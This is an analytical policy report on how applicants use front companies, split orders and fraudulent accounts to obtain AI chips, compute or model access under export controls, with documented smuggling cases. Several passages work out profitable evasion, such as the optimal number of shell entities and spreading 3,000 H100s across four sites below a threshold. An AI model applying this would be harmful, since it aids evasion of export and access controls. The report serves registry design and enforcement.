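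The proportional result comes from research on bankruptcy, where creditors claim more than the estate contains. In 1982, O'Neill introduced the requirement that a claimant should gain nothing by dividing a claim among invented creditors or merging it with others. *Non-Manipulable Division Rules in Claim Problems and Generalizations* (Ju, Miyagawa and Sakai, 2005) shows that, if there are at least three potential claimants, proportional division is the only rule that meets this requirement while distributing the whole estate and giving nobody a negative amount.

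Other rules can deter splitting if the registry can accept mergers. One such rule reduces every applicant's verified need by the same amount, stopping at zero. The splitter's companies would then get nothing, because the reduction would be 88.9 units and each needs only 40. But a genuine applicant that needed 40 units would also get nothing, and if two of the original ten merged, they would get 289 units between them instead of 200.

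Proportional division also protects against borrowed entities. Ju and colleagues give the example of three creditors with claims of 1, 3 and 3 on an estate of 6. If the estate is divided equally, with no creditor receiving more than its claim, they get 1, 2.5 and 2.5. If the second creditor transfers one unit of its claim to the first, each creditor gets 2, so the first two have 4 between them instead of 3.5 and can share the gain. An applicant for compute could do the same by moving a project to a small existing company, without registering a new one. Under proportional division, the transfer would not change their combined award.

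The result assumes that the registry can divide the supply as finely as it likes. Ju and colleagues note that if awards must be whole units, exact proportional shares are no longer available and no rule satisfies all the conditions. Rented computing time is easy to divide, but chips usually come in servers of eight. If the registry guaranteed every applicant at least one server, the splitter could divide its need of 200 chips among 50 companies. Each company's proportional share would be only two chips, but it would get eight, for a total of 400.

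### The cost of proving need

Honest applicants also bear verification costs. In *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents*, Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne (2026) study claimants who pay one rate per unit to prove a true claim and at least as much per unit, including expected penalties, to support a false one. They find that proportional division guarantees honest claims only if proving a true claim is free and supporting a false one costs at least the amount falsely claimed.

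These conditions have to hold in every possible case, and a particular case can be less demanding. In the ten-applicant example, stating one more unit of need brings an applicant about 0.45 units of supply, so exaggerating would stop being worthwhile once each false unit cost the equivalent of about that much supply. The guarantee fails if honest proof costs anything at all, because an applicant that needs almost the whole supply and has little competition gains almost nothing from proving its last few units. It would rather understate its need than pay for the evidence.

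Zumer and colleagues identify another rule that works across the widest range of costs. With ten claimants, it keeps claims honest as long as proof costs at most a tenth of a unit for each true unit claimed and at least nine tenths for each false one. But their model assumes that the number of claimants is known, which is not the case for a registry facing nominal entities.

### Selling access instead

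A registry that cannot judge how much each applicant needs could auction the supply. Applicants would then have to pay for what they claim, but they might still gain by bidding under several names. In *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002) call an auction false-name-proof if each bidder does best by bidding its true value under one name, whatever the others do.

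They show that a standard design, the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction, fails this test. Each winner pays the amount by which its presence reduces the value that the other bidders receive. Suppose two goods are for sale. One bidder values each at 7 and the pair at 14, while a rival values the pair at 12 and a single good at nothing. The first bidder wins both and pays 12, the value the rival loses. If it bids as two people who each want one good, each pays only 5, because the 7 that the other winner receives offsets part of the rival's loss of 12. The bidder then pays 10 in total instead of 12.

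Yokoo and colleagues prove that no auction of this kind can be false-name-proof and also always give the goods to the bidders who value them most. The standard design is still false-name-proof if additional bidders add less value the more bidders there already are. This condition holds for identical goods when each further unit is worth no more to a bidder than the last. Hours on an H100 may fit that description for a company that answers customers' queries, but not for a developer that needs 3,000 chips at the same time and has no use for 1,000. That developer is in the position of the rival in the example, and its presence makes false names profitable.

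If a computing centre serves the shortest jobs first, a user can also wait less by dividing a job into smaller ones. Moulin (2008), in *Proportional scheduling, split-proofness, and merge-proofness*, finds that under any fixed rule for ordering jobs, users can gain by splitting or merging them. One kind of lottery removes both incentives if users care only about their average wait. It draws the job to be served last, with each job's chance proportional to its size, and then repeats the draw for the remaining jobs.

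### The risk of exposure

So far the splitter has run no risk. Suppose now that each entity is entitled to one allowance and that the registry exposes each of a splitter's n entities independently with probability q. If it exposes one, the splitter loses everything. The expected return, in allowances, is

n(1 − q)ⁿ

An honest applicant registers once, has nothing to hide, and gets 1. Splitting into several entities is worthwhile if the formula gives more than 1 for some number of entities.

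| Chance of exposing each entity | Best number of entities | Expected allowances | Chance of losing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 or 20 | 7.2 | 62–64% |
| 10% | 9 or 10 | 3.5 | 61–65% |
| 20% | 4 or 5 | 1.6 | 59–67% |
| 30% | 3 | 1.03 | 66% |
| 31% or more | Splitting does not pay | | |

If registering entities is free, a registry has to expose nearly a third of them before an honest application is always the better choice. But a company that registers the number of entities that maximizes its expected allowances loses everything roughly two times out of three, so one that needs reliable access would probably register fewer. With five entities, each with a 5 percent chance of exposure, a company can expect 3.9 allowances and loses everything 23 percent of the time.

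The formula applies to fixed allowances. When applicants share a limited supply, each new entity also shrinks the shares of the splitter's existing ones. In the ten-applicant example, with equal division and a 5 percent chance of exposure, the splitter does best with nine or ten entities and expects 315 units instead of 100.

The assumption of independence is doubtful, because companies with the same owner often share an address, a director or a payment card. If a single investigation has a 5 percent chance of exposing all the entities and otherwise exposes none, a splitter with twenty entities expects 19 allowances rather than 7.2. It also expects 19 if exposures are independent but the registry closes only the entities it exposes. In both cases, each additional entity increases the expected return.

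Splitting into many companies works much less well if the registry compares applicants with one another. Suppose it has a 5 percent chance of noticing the connection between any two of the splitter's companies. Five companies form 10 pairs, but twenty form 190, so the registry will almost certainly discover a large group. The best number of companies falls to five, with an expected return of 3.0. Comparing files can therefore limit splitting far more than examining each applicant separately, even if the registry is no better at recognising any single connection.

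Costs and penalties lower the return further. If each extra entity costs k and exposure brings a penalty F, both measured in allowances, the expected return becomes

n(1 − q)ⁿ − k(n − 1) − F[1 − (1 − q)ⁿ]

Suppose again that each entity has an independent 5 percent chance of exposure. If each extra entity costs a tenth of an allowance, the best number falls only to 15 and the return to 5.5. A penalty of ten allowances, with no cost per entity, has more effect, lowering the best number to nine or ten and the return to 2.0. With both the cost and the penalty, the splitter does best with seven entities and expects 1.3 allowances, which is hardly worth the effort. A penalty of about 13 allowances would remove the gain even if entities were free. The penalty deters splitting only if the owner has to pay it, since a shell company with no assets can leave a fine unpaid.

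### Applicants with no lawful alternative

An eligible applicant that splits puts at risk the allowance it could have had honestly. A company that the rules bar outright has no such allowance to lose. If it uses one front company, it expects

(1 − q) − k − qF

and the front pays if the result is above zero. At a 31 percent chance of exposure, an eligible applicant no longer gains by splitting, but a barred applicant with a free front still expects 0.69 allowances. Even at 90 percent it expects 0.1. Better detection alone therefore cannot deter it unless exposure is virtually certain.

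If a front costs a tenth of an allowance's value and has a 5 percent chance of exposure, the penalty must exceed 17 times the allowance's value to make the front unprofitable. At a 50 percent chance, the penalty need only exceed 0.8 times that value. Penalties are hard to impose on a principal in a country that will not enforce them, so the burden tends to fall on companies that regulators can reach. The US government may also pressure other governments. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the Commerce Department intends to watch for countries that tolerate evasion and could respond with import restrictions or additions to the Entity List.

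Exposure also has to come early to deter a developer. If it comes after the developer has finished training its model, a high probability of exposure deters little more than a low one.

Some restricted companies can get compute lawfully. A Chinese company can rent H100s abroad below the limit in the November 2026 rule, and it can seek licensed H200s at home. Using a front would be less attractive if a company that was caught could lose that access. A restriction that leaves companies some lawful access may therefore be easier to enforce than a complete ban, though it lets them obtain some compute.

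Applicants that claim a favoured category are usually in between. Suppose a programme gives a start-up 150 units and an established company 100. If creating a nominal start-up costs nothing and the established company would lose its whole allocation if exposed, it gains by creating one when the chance of exposure is below one third. A smaller bonus lowers this threshold. If start-ups received 110 units, it would be about 9 percent.

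### 3,000 chips at four sites

An applicant can stay under a threshold such as the 12 million TPP limit without a nominal entity. A Chinese developer that wants 3,000 H100s needs about 47.5 million TPP, roughly four times the limit. It could instead rent 750 chips at each of four sites, for 11.87 million TPP per site. BIS adds up the TPP of linked sites only, so if the four were unlinked, each would stay under the limit, and the developer could sign every contract in its own name.

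If BIS counts all restricted customers together, another restricted customer renting a single eight-chip server would push a site over the limit. Each site must also have room for at least 1,500 H100s. Otherwise the developer would use more than half of the site's capacity, and the chips would need a licence under the older provision.

Splitting the chips also slows large training runs. The sites have to work separately, so the developer has four clusters of 750 chips rather than one of 3,000. A training run that would take 30 days on 3,000 chips would take about 120 days at one site, assuming the same efficiency. The loss is much smaller for most other work, such as running separate experiments or serving a finished model.

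BIS can still intervene, but only if it knows about the arrangement. According to National Law Review, it may require a licence by informing a supplier that particular chips present an unacceptable risk of ending up in restricted use. Katten advises data centres to track the compute they allocate to each customer group across linked sites. This would let an operator connect several subsidiaries of the same parent, but each of the four operators would still find only 750 chips in its records.

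If the developer needs all 3,000 chips in one place, it can lawfully have at most 757 without a licence. Under a combined count, it would need front companies for the rest, so staying under the threshold would mean concealing ownership.

### One organisation per identity document

According to IT Brew's *OpenAI’s API verification for orgs a ‘first step,’ say analysts* (2025), OpenAI lets each person verify only one organisation every 90 days, which is about four a year. Someone who wanted to verify 20 nominal organisations at once would need 20 people, but five people could verify the same number in nine months.

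Willing people are scarcer than companies. Each person hands over an identity document and risks being linked to whatever the organisation does later, so many will refuse or want payment. A group with many employees therefore has an advantage, which is a form of Douceur's point about unequal resources.

His point about sequential tests applies here too. After 90 days the same document can verify another organisation, while the first organisation may keep its status. OpenAI could close this gap by requiring every organisation to renew its verification within each 90-day period, using a document that no other organisation is using, so that one person could support only one organisation at a time.

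A limit on new organisations also makes existing ones more valuable. Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told IT Brew that criminals can get into a machine that is logging in and "just hijack the credential". Someone who takes over a verified account this way doesn't need a company or an identity document.

If OpenAI applies usage limits to each organisation separately, an additional organisation gives the customer more usage. If not, its main value is as a spare in case OpenAI closes the first. A banned customer with one identity document would wait at most 90 days for a replacement, unless OpenAI also refused the document.

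## What is known about nominal entities obtaining chips or model access?

Whether a front company is worth setting up depends on how likely it is to be exposed, which nobody knows. There is no public count of the nominal applicants that sellers, agencies and AI companies have refused, and nobody can count those that obtained chips or model access undetected. The known cases are those that investigators, reporters and AI companies happened to uncover. In November 2026, the US Justice and Commerce departments said 17 people had been charged with chip smuggling in six investigations under the Trump administration, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*.

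The evidence for these cases varies in strength. A guilty plea or a verdict is a court finding. Indictments, criminal complaints and additions to the Entity List are official allegations, and the government can list a company without proving anything in court. Suppliers' allegations rest on their own records, which outsiders usually cannot inspect. Reporters work from corporate filings, trade data, site visits and unnamed sources, and can rarely establish who directs a company. Official allegations can also fail. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes five prosecutions that have so far led to guilty pleas and judgments, but also to a ruling that excluded key evidence.

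### Shell buyers in the United States

The firmest evidence concerns Hao Global, a Texas company. It and its owner pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export in October 2025, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. The company had been dormant since 2014. In October 2024 it began buying hardware, and it agreed to purchase 3,872 H100s and 3,160 H200s for $160.8 million, Click2Houston's *Sugar Land man pleads guilty to smuggling AI computer chips to China* (2025) reports. Those chips have a combined TPP of about 111 million, more than nine times the limit in the November 2026 rule on rented compute.

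Hao Global provided an American name for the purchases, since a seller needs no export licence to deliver chips to a buyer inside the United States. The company falsely certified that the chips would stay in the country and gave vacant office suites as its business addresses. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) quotes a US attorney as saying that the company had "virtually no assets or resources". The attorney also said that more than $50 million in transfers with ties to China paid for the purchases. A visit to the office or a question about the company's ten years without business would have raised doubts, but it is not known whether the North Carolina supplier tried either.

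Investigators broke up the scheme and stopped about $100 million worth of chips, but about $50 million worth had already reached China, or roughly 2,200 chips at the order's average price. The company faced a fine of up to twice its gross gain, and its owner faced up to ten years in prison. Actual sentences can be much shorter than such a maximum. *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (Clough, 2026) reports that, in another case, a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day for conspiring to export AI chips.

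Prosecutors have charged two other men in connection with the Texas scheme. Prosecutors allege that one man's associates obtained chips through straw purchasers, who buy in their own name for someone else. The Wire China reported that both men pleaded not guilty, and that many of the chips in the scheme were a model the US government had just decided to allow to be exported to China.

A November 2025 indictment concerns Janford Realtor, a company in Tampa, Florida, that prosecutors call a front for buying chips for China. They say that, despite its name, it never took part in a property transaction. They allege that its owners and two other people exported 400 Nvidia A100s through Malaysia and Thailand between October 2024 and January 2025, paid for in part by $3.89 million in transfers from China. Investigators stopped two further shipments, one of ten supercomputers containing H100s and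 one of 50 H200s, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025).

Any seller could have noticed that Janford, an estate agent, was ordering data-centre chips. But prosecutors also charged the owner of the electronics company that supplied Janford. If the prosecutors are right, the owner already knew why an estate agent was ordering the chips. A registration system that leaves the first check to the seller does not protect against a complicit seller unless somebody also checks the seller.

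A complaint from August 2025 alleges that two people used ALX Solutions, a California company, to export chips to China without a licence. Export Compliance Daily's *Chinese Nationals Used US Firm to Illegally Export Chip Tech to China* (2025) reports that they founded the company shortly after BIS began requiring licences for those chips. The timing is consistent with a company created because of the rule, but many genuine AI businesses were founded in the same years.

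### Orders in the names of Asian companies

Until November 2026, a seller could generally ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand without a licence, unless the recipient was a restricted company. A smuggler therefore needed a believable customer in one of those countries.

In one case the checks worked. The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes prosecutors' allegations that three men tried to buy servers for China in the names of Thai companies. The first order, in October 2023, was for 750 servers costing about $170 million, and one of the men certified that they were not destined for China. When the seller was preparing a compliance review, he asked it to include the other two men in the correspondence. The seller replied that one of them had a company based in China, and that it was "odd" that nobody from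 the Thai company was copied in. The chip manufacturer then tried and failed to verify the end user in Thailand. The sale fell through, although the buyers had paid more than $20 million.

In April 2024 the same man allegedly approached the same seller again, for 500 servers in the name of a second Thai company. That order also failed, because of attempts to reach the supposed customer. The signed certificates proved worthless. Such refusals rarely become public, and this one did only because prosecutors brought charges two years later.

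A much larger scheme allegedly got past similar checks. In an indictment unsealed in March 2026, New York prosecutors accused a senior executive of a US server maker, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker of directing a Southeast Asian company to order servers as if for its own use. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* refers to the buyer as "Company-1". The company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025, and at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

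Company-1 faced more scrutiny than Hao Global apparently did. The server maker's compliance team examined documents naming Company-1 as the end user, and in August 2025 auditors inspected its stock and recorded 2,107 servers. Prosecutors say the documents were false and the auditors saw non-working replicas, because the real servers had already gone to China. They allege that the broker helped prepare replicas again in December for a Commerce Department inspection. Such an audit can confirm that a customer exists, rents a warehouse and holds the right number of boxes, but detecting the replicas required switching them on or examining them closely.

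Company-1 does not appear to have been a shell either. Bloomberg's unnamed sources identified it as OBON, a Bangkok company linked to Thailand's national AI initiative, and named Alibaba as one of the final customers, according to AsiaOne's *US suspects Nvidia chips smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand, Bloomberg News reports*. Alibaba said that it had no business ties with OBON, the server maker or the brokers, and that banned Nvidia chips had never been used in its data centres. Reuters could not immediately reach OBON.

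The broker pleaded guilty to four counts in the autumn of 2026, including conspiracy to violate export controls and obstruction of justice, according to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*. His plea establishes his own role but not what the others knew. The executive has pleaded not guilty, and the Taiwan manager remains a fugitive. Prosecutors have not charged the server maker, Super Micro Computer. The company said the alleged conduct broke its policies and that it was cooperating with investigators, according to WTOP News' *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026). Nvidia said in the same report that it gives no service or support to diverted systems.

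Singapore's prosecutors have focused on alleged lies to suppliers rather than on the export itself. In July 2026 they charged four companies, three of them in a group called Aperia. Between November 2023 and February 2025, members of the group allegedly told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that one of its companies would be the end user of the servers it was buying. The fourth company, Luxuriate Your Life, allegedly promised Super Micro that it would keep its servers and lease them out, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chips case*.

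By November, Singapore had charged six companies and five people. The latest charges concern two companies that acquired 917 servers from Aperia International (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips fraud*, 2026; Head Topics, *Singapore charges fifth person in Nvidia chips fraud case*). The servers went to Malaysia, and where they ended up is still uncertain. An anonymous tip prompted the investigation, so supplier checks probably would not have uncovered the case.

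In another indictment, from autumn 2026, US prosecutors accuse the owner of Earthmade Computer in California of sending more than $300 million worth of hardware to China. He and others allegedly gave manufacturers documents naming users in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, and freight companies then sent the servers on. One purchase order, for 27 servers with H100s, came to about $7.6 million. The Los Angeles Times could not reach the owner for comment (*California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China*, 2026). It is unclear whether the named users were accomplices, unsuspecting companies or inventions.

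### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that ran data centres in Southeast Asia, bought about $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia equipment and rented much of it to Alibaba, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. The $4.6 billion figure comes from Bloomberg's review of trade records. US investigators suspect that some of the chips went on to China.

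The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June 2025, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and US and Singaporean officials inspected the company on site, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. The US government added Megaspeed to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, seventeen months after Nvidia stopped selling to it, and until then other suppliers had no public listing to warn them.

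Megaspeed had data centres and paying customers, so what is publicly known does not support calling it a shell company. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent referred to "obviously pass-through shell companies" when he asked whether Nvidia had known its client, as quoted in Head Topics' *US adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist over Nvidia AI chip diversion probe*. Renting to Chinese companies was largely lawful at the time, so the $4.6 billion is the value of purchases, not of smuggled chips. Only chips that went to China, if any did, would count as diversion.

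Prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed. It calls itself a "legitimate and lawful business" and says media reports about it lack verifiable evidence, according to Mint's *Megaspeed blacklisted by US over alleged Nvidia chip diversion to China*. The government listed six other companies on the same day. Bloomberg reported that one of them, Apex Enterprise Solutions in Singapore, belongs to Alibaba, which called the listing "erroneous" and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips.

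### Licensed companies with empty offices

The Commerce Department itself decides on each licence for H200 exports to China. Two of the companies it approved in 2026 had nobody at their listed address when New York Times reporters visited. Both were to assemble the chips into servers for other customers.

New Matrix, set up around mid-2025, is the more obscure of the two. When it received approval, its registered address was a compound outside Beijing where thousands of companies exist on paper, according to the Times investigation in The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026). It later gave an address in an industrial park, where reporters found an empty, unfinished space, and a management office there had no record of the company. Its website named no staff.

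Two of New Matrix's main owners appear in the records of companies connected to Wise Road, a private equity firm that the United States put on the Entity List in 2024. Two analysts told the Times that New Matrix may be a front for companies associated with Wise Road. The Times article contains no reply from New Matrix.

Many companies in China share an address with thousands of others, so the shared address proves little. The combined lack of staff, history and premises is harder to explain in a company about to build servers. Still, New Matrix was founded several months before President Trump decided in December 2025 to allow H200 sales, so its founders may have had another purpose in mind. Nobody outside the government knows what the department learned about the owners. It may have missed the connection, or known of it and approved the company anyway. There is also no public evidence that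 New Matrix has received any chips. H200 shipments to China made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

Maginfra is evidently not a shell company, but an inspector who visited only its registered office might have thought it was, because the office held a few chairs and empty desks behind a locked door. In six months the company imported more than $700 million worth of servers from Malaysia, including over 1,500 at prices typical of advanced AI machines, according to a September 2026 Times investigation republished by The Indian Express. It also agreed to sell $165 million worth of computing equipment to part of a Chinese state-owned bank.

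It is unclear who controls Maginfra. Analysts believe it is an offshoot of Inspur, a large Chinese server maker whose parent group the United States put on the Entity List in 2023. Many of Maginfra's patents name inventors who have worked for Inspur, the two companies share personnel, and their offices are close together, but there is no direct link on paper. Maginfra and Inspur did not respond to the Times. A White House official said the administration had enacted the most rigorous export control regime in modern history, but six current and former officials said the Commerce Department had become reluctant to pursue cases involving China or Nvidia.

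The Times also found that two companies licensed to buy H200s had corporate ties to military suppliers. Zhejiang Yindun Cloud Technology operates partly from a data centre owned by a cloud company that has served military contractors, and Shanghai Jiatang grew out of a state-owned chipmaker that supplies the Chinese military. Neither responded to the Times. Nothing published suggests that either exists only on paper. The objection to them is based on these ties, and a more thorough identity check would not settle whether the ties should disqualify them.

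### Chinese-owned companies in California

Some of the companies that reporters describe as fronts are subsidiaries whose ownership is publicly known. The largest is Aivres, Inspur's subsidiary in Silicon Valley. It used the Inspur name until the United States added Inspur Group to the Entity List in March 2023, and changed the sign outside its office soon afterwards. Two years later, the government added several Inspur subsidiaries to the list, but not Aivres.

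From April 2024 to February 2026, Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of technology from the United States to Southeast Asia. More than $3 billion of it was computers and equipment containing Nvidia's Blackwell chips and other Nvidia products. The Times and the data firm ImportGenius calculated these figures from trade records. The goods went to companies that serve Alibaba, ByteDance and other large Chinese customers.

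Nvidia must have known about Aivres, which was one of its "elite" partners and sponsored its annual conference. An analyst who studied Aivres told the Times that it shared servers, employees and offices with its parent. No one has shown that the chip sales or the exports were illegal, and the Times itself wrote of loopholes. The list covers specific names and addresses, so a check against it would have cleared Aivres. Federal officials have begun looking into the company, which did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia said it sells to well-known partners who work with it to comply with the export rules.

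CBS News examined Aivres and a second Californian customer of Nvidia, RiCloud AI, which belongs to a company headquartered in Shenzhen. Tom's Hardware's *Two Californian Nvidia AI chip customers are really Chinese-owned* summarises the findings and calls both companies fronts, without giving evidence that RiCloud hid its owner from Nvidia, as a front would have. Some Chinese-owned companies in the United States later leased or sold chips to companies in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026).

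A company's line of business can prove little. Agencia Comercial Spirits, a RiCloud customer, was a small whisky importer until it moved into AI in 2025, and it has since committed to data-centre deals worth up to $598 million. To a registry, it might look much like Janford Realtor, but companies may lawfully change their trade, and the reports do not accuse it of diverting chips.

In an earlier case, some former executives of Sugon, a Chinese computer maker with military customers, founded Nettrix after the United States restricted Sugon. Within six months Nettrix was one of China's largest makers of AI servers, and Nvidia, Intel and Microsoft did business with it without breaking American law, according to Tom's Hardware's *Sanctioned China firms creating front companies to acquire AI chips, says report*, which drew on a 2024 Times investigation. A company that builds servers on this scale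 is hardly nominal. It would be a front only if Sugon controlled it, and the executives' history at Sugon does not establish that.

| Entity | Strongest evidence | What it appears to be | Main open question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao Global | Guilty pleas | Shell used as a front | What the supplier checked |
| Janford Realtor | Indictment | Front | Whether the charges hold |
| ALX Solutions | Criminal complaint | New trading company | Whether it had other business |
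| Thai companies, 2023–24 | Criminal complaint | Names on failed orders | Whether the companies took part |
| Company-1 | Indictment; one guilty plea | Front with real operations | Who the final customers were |
| Aperia Group and others | Criminal charges in Singapore | Trading companies | Where the servers ended up |
| Megaspeed | Entity List; no charges | Operating data-centre company | Whether it diverted chips |
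| New Matrix | Press investigation | Possible front | Who controls it |
| Maginfra | Press investigation | Operating company, possible front | Whether Inspur controls it |
| Aivres | Press investigation | Operating subsidiary | Whether any export broke the law |
| RiCloud AI | Press investigation | Operating subsidiary | Where the chips it handled went |
| Nettrix | Press investigation | Successor to a listed company | Whether Sugon had any control |

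### Accounts for hosted models

The evidence about hosted models comes almost entirely from the companies that sell access, and it concerns user accounts rather than registered companies. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It said they used the answers for distillation, which means training one model on another's output. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

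This comes to roughly 700 exchanges per account, which might not look unusual for a working programmer, but the number varied widely. Moonshot allegedly used only hundreds of accounts, so they must have averaged thousands of exchanges each.

The developers apparently didn't open all these accounts themselves. According to Anthropic, they bought access from resellers that run large networks of accounts and replace each one that Anthropic closes. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic does not say how many of these accounts are included in the total of 24,000. Such a reseller acts as a front company would, though it may use only invented names.

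In the sentence of the report most relevant to nominal entities, Anthropic says it had tightened verification for educational accounts, security-research programmes and start-up organisations, "the pathways most commonly exploited for setting up fraudulent accounts". All three categories receive favourable treatment, so the remark is consistent with an incentive to claim one falsely. Anthropic gives no figures for the three routes and doesn't explain whether the false start-ups were registered shells, real companies whose names someone else used, or inventions.

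Anthropic expressed high confidence in its attributions, which it based on technical records and, in some cases, other companies' observations. It has not published the records. It also has an interest in the conclusion, because it competes with the three developers and used the report to argue for export controls. Lichtenberg (2026) noted in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* that Anthropic had announced no lawsuits and that many commentators were sceptical, given the company's own disputes over training data. His article includes no reply from the three developers.

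In June 2026, Anthropic made a similar accusation against Alibaba in a letter to a US Senate committee. Anthropic alleged about 25,000 fraudulent accounts and nearly 29 million exchanges, according to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. The Atlantic Council's article gives no response from Alibaba. The number of accounts is about the same as in February, with far more exchanges per account. The accounts could date from before verification was tightened, so these figures don't establish that the change failed.

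### Disclosed subsidiaries in Singapore

The Financial Times reported in 2026 that OpenAI and Google supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parent companies are on a Pentagon list of firms with likely ties to the Chinese military. The Atlantic Council explains that the list limits the Defense Department's own purchases, and that US export law did not stop the subsidiaries from using the models.

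The suppliers do not appear to have been deceived about ownership. Google said it permits services in Singapore and Hong Kong under terms that forbid distillation. OpenAI said it serves some Chinese-owned companies in places where it can enforce its protections. In June 2026 it suspended users affiliated with Alibaba over suspected distillation, so it evidently knew, or could find out, who they were. These subsidiaries may have real business in Singapore, and the suppliers' eligibility rules allowed them to use the models.

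### Vetted cyber tiers

None of these prosecutions, listings, press investigations or company reports shows a shell company entering a vetted cyber tier, such as OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber. Anthropic comes closest to reporting this when it refers to security-research programmes, but it names no company and describes no specific case. Someone posing as a researcher could exploit such a programme without registering a company.

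The lack of reported cases is weak evidence that the tiers are secure, partly because OpenAI's and Anthropic's tiers date only from 2026. Cases may also be harder to detect from outside. Investigators found many of the chip cases through bank transfers, shipping papers and physical goods, but a shell company that obtained a more permissive model would leave most of its traces in the developer's own logs. The developer could then close the account without telling anyone outside the company.

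## How can a registry check that an applicant is real and who controls it?

A few simple questions would have raised doubts about Hao Global, but Company-1 allegedly used false documents and replica servers to pass much closer scrutiny. A registry therefore has to consider how hard each check is to cheat, as well as what it is meant to establish.

A registry would normally start with records it can look up in minutes, and ask for financial evidence or visit the premises only when an order is large or something looks wrong. In the example of the Singapore company that wants to rent 1,000 H100s in Malaysia, the data centre acts as the registry and has to decide whether the company is real and whether anyone in China controls it.

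### The incorporation record

A company register confirms that the applicant legally exists and can sign a contract. Anyone can usually look up its formation date, registered address and directors online for little or no money. The entry does not establish that the company does anything. *Global Shell Games*, a 2012 study by Findley, Nielson and Sharman, reported that a customer could often obtain a shell company within hours or days for between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars.

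A company's formation date can be a reason for closer checks, for instance if it was formed a month after a new rule took effect. An old company is not necessarily safer, as the long-dormant Hao Global showed. Where private companies must publish accounts, a registry can use them to spot long periods without business. US states generally do not require this, so the registry would have to ask the company for its accounts.

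### Asking for an untraceable company

Many founders pay a corporate service provider to deal with the company register for them. These businesses form companies and often supply an address or a director. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, requires that authorities be able to find out who really owns a company. In many countries, their ability to do so depends on whether the provider asked who the owner was.

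Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether providers that set up companies check their customers' identities. Posing as 21 invented consultants, they sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 providers in 182 countries, asking what a company would cost and which identity documents the provider needed. In the basic version, the consultant came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Denmark or New Zealand. In other versions, the consultant worked in government procurement in a country known for corruption, or for Muslim charities in Saudi Arabia. Some emails mentioned penalties for breaking the rules, and some offered extra money for confidentiality. The researchers assigned the versions at random, so differences in the replies can be attributed to the version sent.

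They counted a reply as fully compliant if the provider asked for a certified copy of a government photo document, and as non-compliant if it asked for no identification at all. Of the providers' replies, 48 percent did not ask for proper identification and 22 percent asked for none. The results outside the United States, with a few US firms included, were as follows:

| Version of the email | Emails sent | No identification required | Certified identification required | No reply |
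|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1,118 | 8.7% | 18.9% | 44.9% |
| Penalties mentioned | 383 | 7.6% | 15.9% | 49.6% |
| Extra payment offered | 381 | 6.0% | 14.2% | 49.9% |
| Corruption risk | 429 | 8.9% | 15.2% | 53.6% |
| Terrorist-financing risk | 425 | 5.4% | 15.3% | 58.1% |

Providers offered an untraceable company to the consultant who posed an obvious corruption risk about as often as to the one from Denmark or New Zealand. They were more careful with the possible terrorist financier, mostly by not replying. Findley and colleagues stress that offering extra money made providers less likely to demand certified documents. But the share that asked for no documents also fell, so the offer did not make an untraceable company easier to get.

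US providers seldom answered foreign customers. Of those that did, 41.5 percent required no identification, against 16.5 percent in the international sample, and only 10 of 1,722 asked for certified documents. Providers in tax havens were stricter than those in rich countries. A customer had to approach more than 25 tax-haven providers on average to find one that would form a company without identification, compared with about 10 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. *Anonymous shell companies*, a peer-reviewed paper by the same team (Allred, Findley and colleagues), also found firms in OECD countries less compliant than those in developing countries.

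The researchers measured only what providers said by email. Some providers might have asked for a passport before completing the sale, which would make the true figures somewhat better. Firms that did not reply were rarely refusing the request, since the vast majority of them also did not answer a harmless question from the researchers.

The team repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021 with more than 5,400 emails. Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, compared the two rounds:

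| Outcome, as a share of all emails | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No identification required | 8.7% | 10% |
| Some identification, not certified | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Certified identification | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Refusal | 10.5% | 14.5% |
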